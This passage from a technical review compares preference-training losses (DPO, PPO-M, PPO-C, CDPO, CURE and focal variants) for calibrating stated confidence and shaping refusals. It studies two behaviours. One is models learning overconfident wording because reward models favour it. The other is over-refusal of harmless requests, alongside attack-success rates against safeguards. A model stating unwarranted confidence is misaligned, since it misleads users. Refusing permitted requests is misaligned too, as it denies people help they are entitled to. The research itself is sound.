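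Much of the bias depends on the prompt. Without the request for a confidence score, ArmoRM favoured the high number on 53% of rejected responses, down from 87% with it. StableLM 2, another DPO-tuned model, favoured the low number about 60% of the time.

A focal term would probably not remove this bias. With two classes it acts almost like a temperature, so it would shrink the rewards for confident wording and for quality by about the same factor, and the reward model would still score the confident version higher.

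### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng, Huang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model before reinforcement learning, using four versions of each pair. With R for the reward, its loss is

−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The loss is low when a high number raises the reward of a preferred response and lowers the reward of a rejected one. After training with this loss, the Llama 3 reward model favoured the high number on 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%, and it still ranked 82% of the original pairs correctly.

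PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence statement from the response, computes the reward r of what remains, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards. With s for the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average is 1 and a response scores 3. A stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 4.6, and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.4. If the response scores −1 instead, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −2.6 and 0.1 raises it to 0.6.

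The table shows results on GSM8K, where Llama 3 reasoned step by step before answering. Average confidence is again the sum of accuracy and ECE. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 43.7% | 98.5% | 51.4% |
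| PPO | 73.9% | 25.7% | 99.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 74.3% | 25.5% | 99.8% | 50.4% |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 19.1% | 96.1% | 55.0% |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 15.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% |

The paper's main result is that PPO-M lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.44 points compared with PPO with confidence prompts. In that baseline, the model is prompted to state its confidence during training, but the reward model is unchanged. The difference between PPO-M and ordinary PPO is nearly the same. Higher accuracy accounts for 2.7 of the 6.4 points, and lower confidence accounts for the rest.

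The same baseline provides the best evidence that biased rewards cause overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, asking for confidence during training raised Llama 3's ECE from 17.7% to 26.5% and its average confidence from about 91% to 98%. Mistral's ECE rose only from 18.7% to 20.6%.

Leng, Huang and colleagues tested two models on six datasets, with and without reasoning, for 24 comparisons. PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of them and PPO-C in all 24. However, PPO-M ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than ordinary PPO in only 13, and PPO-C in 16. Both methods therefore mostly lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike, which a correction after training could also do.

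The form of the rewards may explain this. Suppose a model's responses to some kind of question score 1 above the average 70% of the time and 1 below it 30% of the time. PPO-C's expected adjustment is then 0.8 × (s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence, so it is largest when the model claims complete certainty. PPO-M draws its high confidence scores at random from 7 to 10, so its reward model isn't trained to favor a 7 over a 10 when 7 would be accurate. Neither method favors stating the true probability, as a proper loss would. Their lower ECEs probably depend on training stopping well before the reward reaches its maximum.

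### CDPO

Leng, Huang and colleagues also extended PPO-M to DPO. Their method, Calibrated DPO (CDPO), adds the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss, with DPO's implicit rewards in place of R. They took a model already trained with DPO and trained it further on the calibration data. As a control, they trained the same model on the same data with ordinary DPO and no confidence statements. The table gives the ECE in percent for Mistral with step-by-step reasoning.

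| Test | Original DPO model | More DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 34.6 | 18.9 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 9.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.5 | 21.7 | 17.6 |
| Counting objects | 45.8 | 40.4 | 32.2 |
| Professional knowledge | 49.5 | 36.8 | 29.2 |

CDPO had the lowest ECE on every test except SciQ, where more DPO did better. Without reasoning, CDPO's ECE on SciQ was 9.7%, higher than the original model's 8.5%. Mistral answers almost 90% of SciQ questions correctly, so CDPO may have lowered its confidence too far. In the control, the extra data also helped by itself, although on Llama 3 it helped less and raised the ECE on GSM8K.

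Unlike PPO-M, CDPO ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the original model in all 24 comparisons. For Mistral on GSM8K with reasoning, the chance of a correct ranking rose from 53% to 72%. Llama 3's calibration improved, but its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 56.7% on counting objects.

PPO-M and CDPO give the model new comparisons, and PPO-C changes the reward, whereas a focal or polynomial term only reweights the existing pairs. If those pairs contain no confidence statements, reweighting them cannot teach the model when to state a confidence of 6 instead of 9. Any positive weight also still trains the model towards confident wording if the dataset consistently favours it.

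A focal term would not change much if developers added it to CDPO, either. When two versions of a response differ only in the number, their DPO margin is β times the change in the log-odds between those numbers. CDPO uses β = 0.01, so a shift of 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by 22,000, raises the preference probability only from 0.500 to 0.525. Over that range, a focal term with γ = 2 would act mainly like a lower learning rate.

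### Correcting the confidence of individual claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, build preference pairs that differ almost only in stated confidence. Their method, CURE, makes a model split a long answer into separate claims and give each a probability. A checker compares the claims with search results, and a larger model then raises the stated confidence of supported claims and lowers that of unsupported ones. DPO treats the corrected version as preferred and the original as rejected.

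This stage had mixed effects on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, varied user requests | Accurate claims | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| | ECE | 15.7% | 15.9% |
| | Brier score | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| | True claim ranked above false | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Biographies | Accurate claims | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| | ECE | 43.8% | 19.5% |
| | True claim ranked above false | 61.8% | 68.8% |

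Calibration improved greatly on biographies but not on FactBench. Liu and Wang emphasize the ranking because ECE does not reflect it. The Brier score does, but it also got worse on FactBench. Reporting 82.5% for every claim would have given a Brier score of 0.144, so the stated probabilities were still poor even though their ranking improved.

Liu and Wang also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. When they combined it with a reward for accuracy, the model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. The Brier reward alone gave a lower ECE on FactBench than DPO did (13.6%) but did not improve ranking. They suggest that differences in the claims dominated the reward. The DPO pairs avoid this problem by keeping the claims fixed and changing only the confidence.

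### Predictions for refusals and "I don't know"

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is following a policy about what it should help with, regardless of whether it could answer accurately. A model that replies "I don't know" to an obscure question is abstaining because its confidence is low, and to abstain well it must estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. The loss terms could affect both behaviours through the same mechanism, but they need separate tests.

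Safety training often pairs a refusal with a harmful reply. The two look so different that a model can quickly learn to rank them. A focal term then almost stops increasing the margin between them, while a positive polynomial term keeps increasing it. The following predictions come from the formulas for β = 0.1, not from experiments.

Suppose DPO training on a pair that prefers refusal stops when the gradient falls to the small threshold that fitted Kruzhilov's DPO runs. By then, DPO will have shifted the log-odds towards refusal by 51 nats. If the model originally favours helping with a harmless request that looks harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", by 10 nats, and 30% of the learned shift carries over to that request, DPO adds about 15 nats towards refusal and the model refuses.

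Suppose annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If the reference model favours answering over abstaining by 10 nats, the tuned model at DPO's optimum favours abstaining only when its answers to that kind of question are wrong more than 73% of the time.

| Loss | Shift towards refusal in training | Harmless request | Error rate above which the model abstains |
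|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51 nats | Refuses, by 5 nats | 73% |
| Focal DPO, γ = 2 | 19 nats | Helps, by 4 nats | 94% |
| Poly-DPO, α = 8 | 73 nats | Refuses, by 12 nats | 56% |

A focal term should therefore reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It should hardly change how the model responds to openly harmful requests like those in training, but the model would answer disguised harmful requests more often, since these also receive only part of the learned shift. The model would also guess more often when unsure. A positive polynomial term should have the opposite effects.

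These predictions depend on the training data. If it also includes harmless requests with a helpful reply marked as preferred, a focal term would concentrate on borderline cases among both harmful and harmless requests, and might help the model distinguish between them.

### Experiments on refusal

Refusal pairs are not always easy. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), the pairs came from models that already refused many harmful requests, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO training intended only to increase refusals lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B.

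When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, DPO can make both less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability moves to other responses, some of which comply with the harmful request. A focal term might preserve refusals in this case by stopping at a smaller margin, so the prediction for harmful requests could reverse.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, come closest to testing the proposed mechanism. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on general instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, using four losses. They measured over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless requests with alarming words, and used four other benchmarks for harmful requests.

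Averaged over the models, DPO and SafeDPO gave the best protection against harmful requests but increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. SafeDPO requires an extra margin when the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is not. IPO, which targets a finite log-ratio difference, caused little over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer. This trade-off fits the predictions, since the losses that push the log-ratio difference further on easy pairs led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

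Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa's own loss, came close to DPO in safety without the added over-refusal. Its gradient weight for a pair is

σ(log π(rejected) − log π(preferred) − 1)

The weight is 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.0025 when the preferred one is 5 nats more likely, so pairs the model already ranks correctly soon have almost no effect on training. By contrast, DPO's weight at β = 0.1 is still 0.38 after a 5-nat improvement.

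But Suan differs from focal DPO in other ways. Its weight depends on the tuned model's probabilities, not on how much they have changed from the reference model's. Longer responses usually have lower total probability, so length also affects the weight. Suan also adds a penalty that keeps the probabilities of both responses near their original values, which could reduce over-refusal by itself. The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other losses.

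In an older comparison, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) found a different result for IPO. They tuned Falcon 11B on 47,077 pairs, also from PKU-SafeRLHF, and used an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, to decide whether the responses were safe. The second column covers prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards.

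| Loss | Safe responses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.4% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.04% |
| SLiC | 99.8% | 0.44% |
| Robust DPO | 99.9% | 0.06% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.07% |

Robust DPO's result fits the predictions, because its correction for label errors keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly. But IPO did equally well, although it made models only slightly safer in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests. One possible reason is the size of IPO's target, which is 5 nats when τ = 0.1 and 50 nats when τ = 0.01, so τ can matter more than the choice between IPO and DPO. The starting models also differed.

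Alami and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety score. IPO reduced the share of IFEval instructions the model followed from 38.7% to 27.4%, while robust DPO left it unchanged. IPO may therefore have harmed general usefulness, but the drop does not show whether the model refused more harmless requests.

Changing β does not have a predictable effect either. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on Llama 3.1, DPO produced degenerate answers at 0.01, and larger values did not consistently keep the model closer to the reference. One likely reason is that β also scales DPO's gradient, as Kruzhilov found. These results complicate the predictions, which treat a focal term much like a larger β. A focal term also makes gradients smaller, which could cause similar irregularities.

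The choice of training pairs can matter as much as the loss. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the model answered 91.8% of harmless XSTest requests before safety training with DPO at β = 0.1 and 80.7% afterward. When the training pairs came from standard sampling methods instead of the paper's own procedure, safety reached 100%, but the model answered as few as 51.8% of the harmless requests.

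Even ordinary preference data can change refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between chatbots' answers. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 9.1 points in models whose last stretch of pretraining used web text, and by 6.8 points in models whose last stretch included safety-related text. On XSTest's harmful requests, refusal fell by 15.5 and 11.7 points. Both groups were trained with the same loss, so results from even a well-controlled test of a focal term on one pretrained model might not hold for another.

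None of these experiments adds a focal or Poly-1 term to the loss or varies label smoothing by itself. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) compared ten DPO losses on a small Llama model and found that the standard loss produced the most consistent refusals of harmful requests. A direct test would train the same model on the same preference pairs with several values of γ or α, retune β and the learning rate for each, and compare over-refusal among the trained models that refuse harmful requests at the same rate.

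### Abstention through uncertainty

The refusal experiments concern policy refusals, so they do not test the prediction about "I don't know" responses. CURE offers some evidence on abstention because it can leave out any claim whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the remaining claims more accurate but also leaves out more true ones.

CURE's last training stage also discourages doubtful claims. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − ε for each true claim and −ε for each false one, where ε is a fixed penalty. A claim's expected reward is its probability of being true minus ε, so with ε = 0.6 the model gains by including a claim only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Liu and Wang found that 0.6 gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and that a penalty of 1 made the model too cautious.

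CURE gives developers more direct control over abstention than a focal term would, because they choose the penalty and the threshold themselves. In the DPO example, the error rate at which the model abstains depends on β, the focal term and how strongly the reference model favours answering.

Filtering claims by confidence works only as well as the confidence separates true claims from false ones, and temperature scaling cannot improve that separation. After CURE's full training, a true claim on FactBench had higher stated confidence than a false one 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were assigned at random.
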